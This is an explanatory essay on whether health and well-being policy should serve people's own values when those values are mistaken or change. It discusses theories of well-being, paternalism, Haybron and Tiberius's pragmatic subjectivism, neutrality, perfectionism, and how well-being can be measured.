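# Serving people's own values in policy and medicine when those values are mistaken or change

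## What does it mean to serve people's own values?

Governments and doctors usually justify what they do for people by the good it does them, and many say they mean what those people themselves consider good. Researchers ask citizens and patients how well their lives are going by their own priorities, and health services and governments increasingly use the answers to decide what to fund. In *Well-Being Amenable to Intervention*, a research project at Mississippi State University, the philosopher Alicia Hall describes a woman for whom this practice gives an odd result. Physical accomplishment is central to her life, and she rates her life highly because of it. She then develops a serious, long-term illness. As she adapts, she comes to put relationships first, and she rates her life highly again because she is close to her friends and family.

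Suppose the two ratings are the same. An official who went by them would conclude that the illness had made little difference to her and, as Hall points out, that preventing or treating it would make little difference either. With a fixed budget to divide among diseases, he would spend the money elsewhere. Yet the illness was a disaster by the standards the woman held when she was well, and she would have given a great deal to avoid it. A doctor could face the same problem if one treatment would restore much of her strength but keep her in hospital, away from her family, for most of a year, while another would leave her weak and at home. She should go home according to the values she holds now, but choose the hospital treatment according to the values she used to hold. The official and the doctor may both sincerely want to serve "her values" and still not know what that requires.

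Her case raises two problems, which can overlap. The first is that her values may be mistaken. Perhaps she was wrong to stake so much on physical success when she was well, or perhaps she has since talked herself into wanting only what the illness has left her. The second is that her values have changed, which would be a problem even if she had never made a mistake. Someone can reasonably care most about physical accomplishment or about friends and family, and anyone deciding for her would still have to know which to go by. Sometimes the change itself corrects a mistake or introduces one. Hall adds that a policy can cause the change. A programme that teaches people that a better life is possible may make them less satisfied for a time, because they now judge their lives by a higher standard, and yet lead them to make improvements they would otherwise never have tried.

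### Theories of well-being

Philosophers usually use "well-being" or "welfare" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, which is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The word "ultimately" excludes things that are good only for what they bring. Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which is good for most people because it saves them pain and trouble later, but does nothing for a person who has no teeth. A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for people in itself.

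Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. To compare the woman's life before and after her illness, a hedonist would want to know how she feels from day to day, including her pain, and would treat her overall rating as at most a clue to that. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The woman can no longer excel physically, as she once wanted to. But she no longer much wants to, and she has what she wants now. For a desire theorist, whether the illness has harmed her depends on whether her old desire still counts.

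Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Their lists commonly include happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement. On such a view, the woman has lost some achievement, and this is bad for her however little she minds it. Her friendships were good for her all along, even in the years when she gave them less thought.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares ways of improving well-being, points to a fourth view that has attracted less attention, on which well-being consists in life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. Anyone who holds this view has to accept the odd result that the woman is exactly as well off as before if both of her ratings were sincere and they match.

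The philosopher William Frankena put health on a long preliminary list of things that are ultimately good for people, but Heathwood argues that it doesn't belong there. He imagines a patient called Giles, who falls into a coma after an accident and dies two days later. In one version of the story, the rest of Giles's body is in perfect health. In the other, one of his kidneys is slightly bruised. Heathwood finds it clear that Giles is no better off with the perfect kidney, and concludes that health is good only for what it makes possible. A coma may be too severe a test, since health could matter in itself only as part of a conscious life. But even if health is good in itself, much of what is bad about a chronic illness plainly lies in the pain it causes and the activities it rules out, and the theories disagree about what those activities are worth to someone who has stopped caring about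 them.

### Subjectivism and objectivism

A more general division, between objectivism and subjectivism about well-being, cuts across these families. Heathwood introduces it with a question modelled on one in Plato's *Euthyphro*: do people want and enjoy friendship because it is good for them, or is it good for them because they want and enjoy it? Objectivists hold that some things are good or bad for a person whatever her attitudes, so wanting friends is a fitting response to something already good. Subjectivists hold that what is good for a person depends wholly on her own attitudes. An objectivist would say that the woman in Hall's example has come to appreciate something that was already benefiting her, while a subjectivist would say that her friendships now benefit her more because she cares about them more.

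Desire theories are subjectivist and list theories objectivist. Hedonism is harder to classify, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists it as only "arguably" subjective. Its classification depends largely on whether pleasure is itself a favourable attitude or a feeling that would be good for people whatever their attitude to it. Some subjectivists appeal to the attitudes a person would have with better information or more reflection, rather than the person's actual attitudes. Philosophers call this idealisation.

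Heathwood argues for subjectivism using the case of Ira, a happy autistic man who gets no pleasure from company. In his twenties, Ira keeps up several friendships because people have told him that he should. They feel like obligations and never bring him anything else he wants, and when he finally lets them lapse, he wonders why he did not do so sooner. Heathwood concludes that the friendships did Ira no good at all. He mentions the possible reply that a connection without any warmth on one side may not be a friendship, in which case Ira's story has no bearing on the value of real friendship. That reply does not apply to his other example, a student who dutifully learns medieval Japanese history because an expert has listed knowledge as a good. She undoubtedly has the knowledge, but it is hard to see how she is better off, since she has no interest in it, never will, and never finds a use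 for it.

Objectivists often cite the case of a man whose strongest wish is to count blades of grass, though the counting gives him no pleasure. Most people feel that he would be better off wanting something else, and a subjectivist must either deny this or argue that he would want something else if he thought about it properly. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so officials have to set health budgets without an answer.

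### Preferences and values

The woman's values differ from her preferences. A preference is a desire or a ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person sees a reason for it. She may prefer tea to coffee, or want to skip physiotherapy because it is raining. To value something is to care about it in a fairly stable way and to see it as giving you reasons to act. She values her friendships, so even on a day when she would rather speak to nobody, she still thinks she has a reason to return her sister's call. Someone who gave her whatever she wanted at each moment could therefore serve her values badly.

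Some philosophers base a theory of well-being on values. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) starts from the idea that it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. One objection he tries to answer is that people's values can conflict with their physical and emotional needs, as the woman's would have if she had trained through one injury after another in her athletic years. Another is that people sacrifice themselves for what they value.

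Heathwood's example of a college student called Korva illustrates the second objection. Korva loves meat but comes to believe that buying it from factory farms is indefensible. If she gives it up, she will enjoy her meals less, feel more distant from friends and family who tease her about it, and become less healthy because she eats poorly. If she keeps buying it, she will rarely think about the issue again and will feel good about her life. Her values require her to give up meat even though doing so would leave her worse off, so serving her values is different from serving her well-being.

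The philosophers Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, deal with this by narrowing the class of values that count. They argue that policies meant to improve people's lives should promote their "personal welfare values", the values that they see as bearing on their own well-being. Korva's vegetarianism therefore falls outside the class if she regards it as a sacrifice she makes for animals, but inside it if she is an Aristotelian who thinks that nobody can live well while acting badly. The values of the woman in Hall's example count both before and after they change, since she judges how well her own life is going first by her physical accomplishments and later by her relationships.

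### Acting for another person's good

Knowing what is good for someone does not by itself give anyone a reason, or a right, to bring it about. Weak welfarism is the view that people's well-being is one proper aim of policy, alongside others such as justice or liberty. Strong welfarism is the view that it is the only one. A weak welfarist could hold that the state owes the woman treatment in fairness, even if it would add little to her well-being, whereas a strong welfarist would have to justify treating her entirely by the effect on well-being, hers or someone else's. Haybron and Tiberius assume that some policies may legitimately aim at well-being. That assumption requires only the weak view, and most people who don't want governments to maximise happiness can accept it.

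Acting for people's good becomes paternalism when it overrides or bypasses their choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives three conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another: he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, he does so without her consent, and he does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. A doctor who keeps a prognosis from a patient to spare her distress meets these conditions, but a health service that pays for a treatment patients are free to refuse does not.

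Paternalism is hard when the person interfering imposes a standard of what is good that the other does not share, and soft when he steers her towards ends she already has. If the woman's doctor never mentions the treatment that would let her stay at home, because he thinks an active life is better than a sociable one, he is a hard paternalist. If he plays down a small risk so that she will accept a drug that lets her travel to see her family, he is a soft one. He still deceives her, so this can be wrong too. Milder examples of soft paternalism include the "nudges" that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, on the assumption that most want to save but fail to get round to it.

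These words have other uses in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on paternalism uses "weak" and "strong" for the contrast between means and ends. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience, while a strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she prefers the wind in her hair. "Soft" paternalism in that entry is the view that the state may step in only to make sure that a person knows what she is doing and does it voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, a soft paternalist in this sense would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him go on.

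It is sometimes unclear whether a standard is a person's own or someone else's. The woman's doctor might think that she has given up on physical activity too soon, and that she would agree if she were less tired and discouraged. If he acted on this, he would go against what she values now for the sake of something he thinks she also values. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, accounts for such cases by asking whether a person's present judgement is mistaken by a standard internal to her own point of view, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by a wholly external one. Applying this test requires some way to find out what her ideal self thinks, and a doctor with strong opinions about exercise may be too quick to assume that his patients' ideal selves share them.

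### Three questions about one patient

A case like this raises three questions that are easily confused: what is good for the woman, what other people may do for her good, and how far her own judgement is evidence of what is good for her. Theories of well-being answer only the first. An objectivist might be convinced that she would be better off striving for some physical achievement and still deny that anyone may push her into it. He could argue, as a Kantian would, that taking a decision away from a competent adult, however mistaken she is, treats her as a means to her own good. A subjectivist might be willing to interfere with people who are about to undermine their own goals.

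How much weight her judgement deserves as evidence of her well-being is a separate question. An objectivist can give it great weight, since nobody else knows her life so well. Even if her attitudes determine what is good for her, as a subjectivist believes, she may misdescribe them, so a subjectivist can distrust a particular answer. She may put on a brave face for her family, or fail to notice how much she misses running. Her two ratings of eight out of ten, one by the standard of physical accomplishment and the other by the standard of close relationships, do not show whether her well-being has stayed the same or fallen. Hall complains that existing surveys record how people assess their lives by their current standards and are poorly equipped to reveal whether other standards would serve those people better in the long run.

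Haybron and Tiberius try to determine what policy-makers may do without first deciding what is good for anyone. Their view, pragmatic subjectivism, is that respect for persons rules out basing policy on any theory of well-being, subjectivist or objectivist, and that officials should instead promote whatever the people concerned see as good for them. For the woman in Hall's example, that means her relationships now, though before she fell ill it would have meant her physical accomplishments.

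## Why should a policy answer to the values of the people it is meant to help?

Haybron and Tiberius argue from respect for persons to pragmatic subjectivism roughly as follows.

1. Some policies may legitimately aim at people's well-being.
2. Competent adults have authority over their own personal affairs, including how their own lives are to go well (agent sovereignty).
3. A policy that officials adopt for the good of such adults must therefore be one that those adults would accept if they were moderately informed and reflective (the consent test).
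4. They would accept it as a policy for their good only if it made their lives better by standards they themselves hold.
5. So the standard of "better" in well-being policy must be the beneficiaries' own.

The main reason is agent sovereignty, a person's authority over her own affairs, which includes the authority to decide badly. Suppose a woman turns down a better job in another city to stay near her sister. Her brother may be right that she will regret it, but he would wrong her if he accepted the job in her name. Officials who set out to improve her life are dealing with the same affairs, and they have far more power over them than her brother does.

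If she has that authority, an official who claims to act for her good needs something like her agreement. He can rarely get it directly, because a council cannot ask every resident to approve every bus route, and a resident who dislikes the route cannot opt out of it. The consent test therefore depends on what people would accept if they knew the main facts and had thought about them. A man may oppose a new clinic only because he has heard, wrongly, that it will replace the hospital. The clinic can still pass the test if he would welcome it once he knew the truth. The word "moderately" limits how much knowledge and rationality officials can assume. If the test depended on what a perfectly rational citizen would accept, an official who admired Aristotle could justify Aristotelian policies by claiming that such a citizen would be an Aristotelian.

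For a policy to be for people's own good, they must share its standard of well-being as well as accept the policy. Suppose officials measure well-being by pleasure and conclude that an Old Order Amish community would be better off with television. The Amish might believe all the research on how much people enjoy television and still refuse it, because they do not think that a more entertaining life is a better one. More facts would not change their minds, so the policy fails the test. They might agree to help pay for other people's television out of fairness, but then nobody could claim that the policy was for the good of the Amish.

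A single policy may therefore have to meet several standards. Haybron and Tiberius say it should promote pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. They think this strengthens the case for well-being policy, and it addresses the common fear that a ministry of well-being would pick one theory of the good life and apply it to everyone.

### Why officials should not adopt subjectivism either

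Haybron and Tiberius hold that officials must go by people's own standards, but they do not claim that those standards determine what is good for people, as a subjectivist might. One reason not to base policy on subjectivism is that some subjectivist theories would lead officials to override people's values. A simple desire theory counts it as good for a gambler to place the bets he craves, even if he is an Aristotelian who thinks that gambling degrades him.

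Officials would promote the same things under other subjectivist theories as under pragmatic subjectivism. If a person's good consists in realising what she values, anyone who promotes her good will promote what she values. The views differ only in the reason an official would give her, but Haybron and Tiberius think the reason matters. A woman who prays every morning probably thinks she cares about prayer because it is good. If her government announced that prayer is good for her only because she cares about it, it would be contradicting her, while speaking on her behalf, on a question she takes very seriously.

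A state can wrong people by publicly ranking them below others, which Nussbaum (2014) calls "expressive subordination" in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, an essay first published in 2011. Her main target is the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wants to build the liberal state on an ideal of personal autonomy, in which people direct their own lives. Raz also holds that many incompatible ways of living are good. Most religions and many secular outlooks reject one or both of these claims. Nussbaum points out that a believer in Raz's state might be fully tolerated and still hear from her government every day that its view of life is right and hers is wrong. Officials would also be free to try to convert her. Nussbaum considers this a form of religious establishment, even though Raz's ideal is secular. She cites Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote in a 1984 United States Supreme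 Court case that a government that endorses a religion tells everyone else that they are outsiders.

Many people reject subjectivism about well-being too, so the same complaint applies to a state that adopts it. The complaint is more serious for some policies than for others. A national index that defined a good life as a satisfied one, and that ministers cited every year, would come close to an official creed. But a parks department that used satisfaction as a rough guide would hardly make anyone a second-class citizen.

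Respect for persons is a moral idea, and some people reject it. Nussbaum accepts that a state founded on equal respect cannot treat a defence of slavery as just another view of life. She also wants the state to protect people's freedom to leave one way of life for another, which she and the political philosopher John Rawls call political autonomy. The state can do this without declaring that self-directed lives are better than lives of obedience. Respecting agent sovereignty need not involve that claim either. A monk who vows obedience to his abbot is exercising authority over his own affairs, and officials who respect that authority will not tell him he would be better off making up his own mind.

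### From preferences to values

Officials who agree to use people's own standards still have to decide which attitudes express those standards. Economists usually go by preferences, which they infer from what people choose or would pay. Haybron and Tiberius argue for values instead, partly because people have desires they see no reason to satisfy.

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, borrows an example from Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and you have an ample supply. On a simple desire theory, you are now much better off because you satisfy an intense desire every day, but hardly anyone would call this an improvement. Raibley adds more ordinary cases, such as a diner who momentarily wants ketchup more than anything else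 and an angry driver who wants revenge on other drivers. He uses these cases to argue about what well-being is. Pragmatic subjectivists can draw the weaker conclusion that people would not accept a policy of satisfying all their desires as being for their good.

Preferences are also a poor way to describe what people refuse to trade. Haybron and Tiberius mention an artist who will not give up her integrity for money. She would like more money, so if integrity were just another thing she wanted, selling out should make her better off at some price. An economist could reply that her price is very high, or even infinite. That would describe her choices correctly, but it would not distinguish her from a man with a severe phobia, who might also refuse any sum to touch a spider even though he sees nothing valuable in avoiding spiders. He might be grateful for a programme that cured him of his reluctance,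 while the artist would be appalled by one that removed hers.

The difference matters more when many small wishes add up. Suppose a developer wants to knock down a woman's home and build a shop that thousands of people would find slightly more convenient than the one they use now. If officials add up preferences, enough short walks saved will outweigh her loss, however attached she is to the place. For Haybron and Tiberius, the wish for a nearby shop carries no weight against forcing her from her home, because the shoppers themselves do not think their lives are going worse without it. But if a frail man cannot reach the old shop and values doing things for himself, his wish expresses a value, and officials would have to weigh it.

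This rule is less convincing when small conveniences add up for one person. Twelve changes that each save a mother five minutes a day would give her another hour with her children. She may value that hour a great deal, though she would have called each change trivial. An official who dismissed the changes one at a time would overlook their total benefit.

Governments also help to create the preferences that they later claim to serve. If a government has spent fifty years building roads and letting bus services decline, most people will prefer to drive. A minister who then builds more roads because people prefer driving is partly responding to a preference that earlier governments helped create. Haybron and Tiberius treat this influence on consumer tastes as another reason to go by values. People who drive usually care about getting to work, seeing their friends and keeping their children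 safe, and a good bus service might do more for all of these than another road. Policies can change people's values too, but a change in preferences usually matters less to people, who can give up a favourite brand, or even a car, without feeling that anything important to them has changed.

### Which values count

People value many things that have little to do with their own lives. A man may care about the survival of a distant species, or want his neighbours to be more pious. If well-being policy promoted everything people value, officials would judge the neighbours' lives partly by his standards, even though the neighbours have authority over their own lives. Haybron and Tiberius avoid this by counting only personal welfare values.

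The restriction helps with a famous example from Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975), in which a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about eating well, but he has a weaker claim to other people's help with the monument than to their help in getting enough to eat. Pragmatic subjectivists can explain this if he wants the monument for the god's sake and not to improve his own life. A policy that aims at well-being can then leave the monument out and still count his hunger. He remains free to build it, and officials may have other reasons to help him, such as a policy of supporting religious buildings of every kind.

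But if he believes that nobody can live well without honouring his god in this way, the restriction no longer excludes the monument. Scanlon thought that subjective standards give badly counterintuitive results about whose claims are urgent, and that people seem to use objective ones, though he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. A pragmatic subjectivist could answer that the man's own values determine what benefits him, so the monument would improve his life, but that justice limits what he may ask others to contribute.

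### Two uses of one budget

Suppose a council applies the view in a neighbourhood with 100 adult residents and money for one project on an empty site. Sixty residents think a good life depends mainly on quiet and community, and forty think it depends mainly on achievement. The council could build a garden with a small meeting hall, or it could build workshops and studios that stay open until midnight. It asks residents to rate, from −10 to 10, how much each project would help or damage what they think makes their lives go well.

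| | 60 residents who prize quiet and community | 40 residents who prize achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden and hall | +3 each | +1 each | 220 |
| Workshops and studios | −2 each | +6 each | 120 |

The garden's total is 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220, and the workshops' total is 40 × 6 − 60 × 2 = 120. By the residents' own standards, the late-night noise and busier street from the workshops make sixty lives worse. An official who thought only achievement mattered would have recorded no loss. The official may not discount the loss by arguing that the sixty would benefit from more ambition. If some of the sixty also disapprove of how hard their neighbours work, their disapproval does not count against the workshops, because it concerns other people's lives.

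The garden scores higher if a point means the same for everyone, but the argument from respect does not show that it does. Suppose that each point for a resident who prizes achievement is worth *w* points for a resident who prizes quiet. The garden then scores 180 + 40*w* and the workshops score 240*w* − 120, so the workshops score higher whenever *w* is greater than 1.5. Nobody can find the right value of *w* from the survey alone, since a potter and a retired man may both answer "six" and mean different things. The official cannot derive it from the residents' values either, because the two groups disagree about what matters. If she set *w* at 2 because she thought achievement more important than quiet, she would again be relying on her own theory of the good life.

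Adding up may also be the wrong method. The garden leaves nobody worse off, so an official who puts avoiding losses before producing gains would have reason to choose it. If the forty were mostly unemployed and had much worse lives than the sixty, an official who prioritised the worst off might choose the workshops. The consent test does not settle this. The sixty would not accept the workshops as a policy for their own good, but they might accept them as fair to their neighbours, particularly if the last project had favoured the sixty.

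The scores are less certain than they look in a table. In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, an earlier version of their argument, Haybron and Tiberius (2012) suggest various ways of finding out what people value, but they conclude that no single method is authoritative and that the answer will often be somewhat indeterminate. For example, a resident who longs for quiet every Sunday and for achievement every Monday could be counted under either value. Haybron and Tiberius would still include subjective well-being, roughly how happy and satisfied people are, among a government's headline measures because so many people value it deeply. An official can therefore use the measure without claiming that happiness is what makes every life go well.

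### Neutrality and public reason

Pragmatic subjectivism has much in common with liberal neutrality. Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, describes neutralism as the view that governments should not base laws or policies on any view about how people should live. On this view, governments should provide a framework in which people can pursue their own views of the good life, whether or not those views are plausible. According to *Justice and human good*, the usual argument for neutrality is that a legitimate state does not coerce people to comply with values they could reasonably reject. It also notes that some people describe neutrality as religious toleration extended to every question about the good life.

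A strict neutralist might tell the council in the example to ignore the disagreement about quiet and achievement. It could share out the money equally, or spend it on something useful to almost everyone, such as better pavements. Haybron and Tiberius let officials act on residents' views of the good life, provided that they use each view only to judge the lives of the people who hold it. The resulting policy will often favour one way of life over another. If the council builds the garden, the neighbourhood will suit people who love quiet better than people who want to make things at night. The council can defend this by saying how many residents the garden helps and how much, without saying that a quiet life is better.

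This defence fits what Rawls called public reason. Stark (2020) explains that, for Rawls, citizens should justify the terms of cooperation they propose by reasons that others can reasonably accept, and should not base those terms on their own "comprehensive doctrines", which are their religious, philosophical or moral views about life as a whole. Stark reads him as suggesting that people could accept terms based on a doctrine they reject only if they were in a subordinate position. An ambitious potter who does not care for quiet can still accept the reason "Most of your neighbours value quiet, and a garden would give them some", but not "Quiet is the highest good". Rawls restricted his requirement to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and to roles such as judge, legislator and voter. Haybron and Tiberius apply a similar restraint to any policy that aims at people's well-being,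 even one about how to use an empty site.

Rawls and his followers also have to decide which outlooks are "reasonable" enough to count. Rawls sometimes required a doctrine to be more or less consistent and coherent. Nussbaum objects that this would count against many people who believe in astrology, and against Christians who believe in the Trinity, which many of them think human reason cannot grasp. She would call a doctrine reasonable if its holder respects other citizens as equals, whatever their reasons for believing it. A council that followed her would not ask whether a resident's love of quiet came from scripture, a horoscope or a bad year in a noisy flat. The consent test is a little stricter, since it depends on what the resident would accept if she were moderately informed and reflective. Perfectionists can use this in their argument.

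### The perfectionist objection

Perfectionists think governments may promote good lives by a standard that citizens might not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes between philosophers who derive the human good from human nature and those who start with a list of objective goods, and puts Richard Arneson in the second group. Thomas Hurka starts from human nature and, according to Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*, focuses on people's physical capacities and their theoretical and practical rationality. Perfectionists need not favour forcing people to live well. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* lists Arneson among the philosophers who think the state may promote the good life by moderate measures.

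Moderate measures make it harder to argue from agent sovereignty to the consent test. Suppose a government subsidises museums because ministers believe that art improves people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of perfectionism without coercion gives the example of a subsidy funded by a voluntary state lottery rather than taxes. Nobody has to visit the museums either, so a perfectionist can say that the government has left people's authority over their own affairs intact. On this view, respect requires officials not to interfere with people, but it does not require officials to agree with them about what is good. Similarly, a friend who gives a man a concert ticket because she thinks he needs more music in his life is not being disrespectful.

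A pragmatic subjectivist could reply that a government differs from a friend. The friend spends her own money and speaks for herself, but ministers speak for all citizens, including the man they think is wasting his evenings. The lottery money is also public, and they could have spent it on something he values. If they subsidised the museums for the sake of the art, he would have less reason to feel insulted. But then the subsidy would not be a well-being policy, and Haybron and Tiberius's argument would not apply to it.

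The reply is weakest where people can easily decline what officials offer. If nobody values museums, the museums will stay empty, and people's own standards will have prevailed. The reply is much stronger for policies that nobody can decline. The sixty residents cannot opt out of noise at midnight, and a patient cannot opt out of a rule that excludes her illness from those a health service will treat. Officials who use their own standard of a good life to decide which illnesses to include have not interfered with her in the usual sense, since they have only failed to provide something. Yet they have decided, for what they call her good, that what she cares about matters less. If respect required only non-interference, she could not complain that they had failed to respect her.

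Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, answers Nussbaum by questioning her account of respect. He argues that an adequate account must include epistemic elements, which concern the quality of people's reasoning as well as their attitude to others, and that perfectionists can then offer an appealing account of respect too. Mang's (2015) doctoral thesis in politics also defends a moderate perfectionism against the demand for public reason.

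The consent test seems to support Wall up to a point, because it already sets aside what people say when they are misinformed. A pragmatic subjectivist therefore has to explain why officials can respect a man while correcting his belief about the clinic, but not while correcting his belief that art is a waste of time. The best candidate explanation is that the man can look at the plans for the clinic and will then regard the correction as serving his own ends, while there is no comparable way to show him that he is wrong about art. The difference is less clear when a value depends on a factual mistake, as it would if he avoided museums because he thought they were only for graduates.

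Perfectionists can also point out that people usually want their lives to be good, not just to fit their current opinion of what is good. A woman who has devoted herself to achievement would not want to go on doing so if achievement were worthless. They can argue that an official therefore serves her deepest wish by giving her what is really good for her. However, this wish gives the official no guidance, because almost everyone has it. All 100 residents in the example would ask for what is really good, but 60 would expect a garden and 40 would expect workshops. The official would have to decide for herself what is good for them, which agent sovereignty was supposed to prevent. She would have more reason to risk this if people were often badly wrong about their own good, which Haybron and Tiberius doubt.

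Nussbaum thinks that the best argument against her kind of liberalism comes from the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin. Okin believed that most religions and traditional cultures are fundamentally sexist, and that Rawls had asked too little of them by requiring only that they accept women's equality as citizens. Nussbaum replies that most religions have moved towards equality along with the cultures around them, and that public schools may use rational argument to undermine demeaning stereotypes. But she concedes that progress will probably be slower without deeper cultural reform. Pragmatic subjectivists may have to accept a similar drawback. If a woman sincerely thinks that her life goes well to the extent that she obeys her husband, they cannot reject her standard simply because they have a better one.

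### Children, adults without capacity and animals

Agent sovereignty belongs to competent adults, so the argument does not cover everyone whose well-being a policy might affect. A three-year-old has strong wishes but no settled view of what would make her life go well, and nobody thinks her parents need her informed agreement to send her to nursery. Officials who plan her education need some other standard. It is hard for them to aim at the values she will hold as an adult, because her education will help to determine those values. They could instead try to leave her able to choose for herself, and Nussbaum and Rawls both want to protect places where children learn about ways of life other than the one they grew up in. Officials would still have to decide how much enjoyment she should give up now for wider choices later, and she has no considered view to guide them.

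Some adults who lack capacity held clear values before they lost it, so their carers can ask what they would have accepted. An adult with a profound intellectual disability may never have formed such values. She will have pleasures, fears and attachments, and her carers will reasonably go by these. But when they decide that she should put up with a frightening dental appointment to avoid toothache next month, they are relying on their own judgement of what is good for her.

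Animals raise the same problem in a purer form, because a hen neither accepts nor rejects any standard of well-being. Officials who write rules for poultry farms have to decide whether sparing hens pain is enough, or whether hens should also have room to scratch and nest. They cannot decide this without some view of what is good for a hen.

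## Can officials defer to people's values without a theory of what is good for them?

Competent adults have their own views about what is good for them, and Haybron and Tiberius think officials can rely on those views without adding one of their own. Their main reason is respect, but they also argue that a minister who tries to work out what well-being really is may well get it wrong, even with expert advice. Citizens can get it wrong too, but their values tend not to be radically mistaken. A government that promotes what its citizens value will therefore probably do more for their well-being than one that promotes its own idea of well-being.

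*No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* (Hersch, 2020) describes deferring to people's values as crowdsourcing. Officials cannot check anyone's opinion about the good life against the truth, so they go by everyone's opinions and trust that most people are roughly right. Haybron and Tiberius add that the main theories of well-being largely agree about what matters most for most people, even if they disagree about why. If a town's water is contaminated, a hedonist will want it cleaned because illness is painful, a desire theorist because people want to stay well, and a list theorist because of health itself or the activities it allows. The residents want clean water too, so an official can order new pipes without deciding which theory is right.

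Officials also face fewer disputed cases than philosophers do. Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* (2018), imagines a woman who wants to buy her husband a birthday present but becomes severely anxious about finding the perfect one. A desire theorist might think buying it is good for her, while a hedonist might think it is bad for her. Officials don't need to settle this dispute, because liberal governments don't have policies on birthday presents. Officials also make rules for whole populations, and can ignore disputes that arise only about particular individuals or in imaginary cases. Some disagreements still matter for policy. For example, if most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, a desire theorist may consider a national park a waste of money, while a list theorist may consider it a good investment.

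### Choices as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has another way to avoid choosing a theory, which Hersch (2016), in *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory*, sets out and criticises. Hausman does not equate well-being with the satisfaction of preferences, but he thinks that people's choices can still be evidence of what is good for them, much as a wet umbrella is evidence of rain. He thinks officials can rely on this evidence when three conditions hold:

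1. People have true beliefs about the options open to them.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They are choosing with their own well-being in mind.

Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. A woman who meets all three will not drink it. If she does drink it, she may not know what arsenic is, or she may be too distressed to judge whether dying would be bad for her. She may also know exactly what she is doing, and drink it because nothing else will convince the authorities that the same poison is in millions of people's water. Her choice then shows what she cares about, but it is not evidence that the drink is good for her. Hausman's third condition excludes choices like this one, much as the restriction to personal welfare values excludes values that do not concern a person's own welfare.

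To judge whether people are competent judges of their own good, an official seems to need to know what is good for them. Hausman answers that the official can rely on platitudes that almost everyone accepts whatever theory they hold, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. But if a platitude already settles what to do, she does not need to look at anyone's choices. Hersch suggests that choices could help with questions that platitudes do not cover, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. If people choose well in the cases she can check, she might trust their choices in similar cases that she cannot check.

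Hersch accepts this step for the sake of argument but objects that it supports other measures just as well. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how well their lives are going, so officials have a similar reason to use surveys of life satisfaction. Officials should sometimes distrust the answers, since in one experiment people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being happier with their lives as a whole. But people's choices are sometimes untrustworthy too. When choices and surveys favour different policies and officials have no particular reason to doubt either, Hausman's conditions do not help them decide.

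A study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) shows how far two reasonable measures can diverge. The length of the procedure was almost uncorrelated with patients' later preferences (0.03). The average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes predicted those preferences much better (0.67). As an invented example, suppose one patient's pain in successive three-minute periods is 2, 5 and 8, and another's is 2, 5, 8, 4 and 2. The second patient has all the pain of the first plus six more minutes of milder pain, for a total of 21 rather than 15. But the average of worst and last is 8 for the first patient and 5 for the second, so the second will probably remember the procedure as less bad.

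An official who adds up pain from moment to moment will favour the shorter procedure, while one who goes by patients' later preferences will favour the longer. It is not obvious whether less pain is better than a better memory of pain. A pragmatic subjectivist would ask patients which they care about. Their answers would give officials some guidance, but many patients will say only that they value not suffering, and will never have considered whether they mean the pain or the memory.

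### Do officials need a yardstick?

Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt to do without a theory, but he thinks it is redundant where the theories agree. If officials stick to clean water and the relief of pain, any of the main theories would lead them to the same policies. They need more help when choosing between quiet and achievement, or between a patient's safety and her independence. Officials would therefore rely most on people's values in these cases, even though those values are more likely to be mistaken there.

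Hersch also asks how officials could identify personal welfare values. Haybron and Tiberius leave this practical question for later, since most policy concerns values that are easy to classify, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. Hersch replies that one must know which values are personal welfare values before judging whether they are good evidence of well-being.

Hersch argues that even if officials could identify people's values, they would need a standard for deciding when to trust them, and the obvious standard is a theory of well-being. Suppose a man avoids medical treatment because he thinks that doing without it is part of a good life. An objectivist will say that he may be wrong about his own good. Officials who assume that he cannot be wrong have adopted subjectivism, while those who accept that he might be need some way to tell whether he is. Hersch concludes that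 the epistemology of well-being, which concerns what anyone can know about it, does not favor any one theory.

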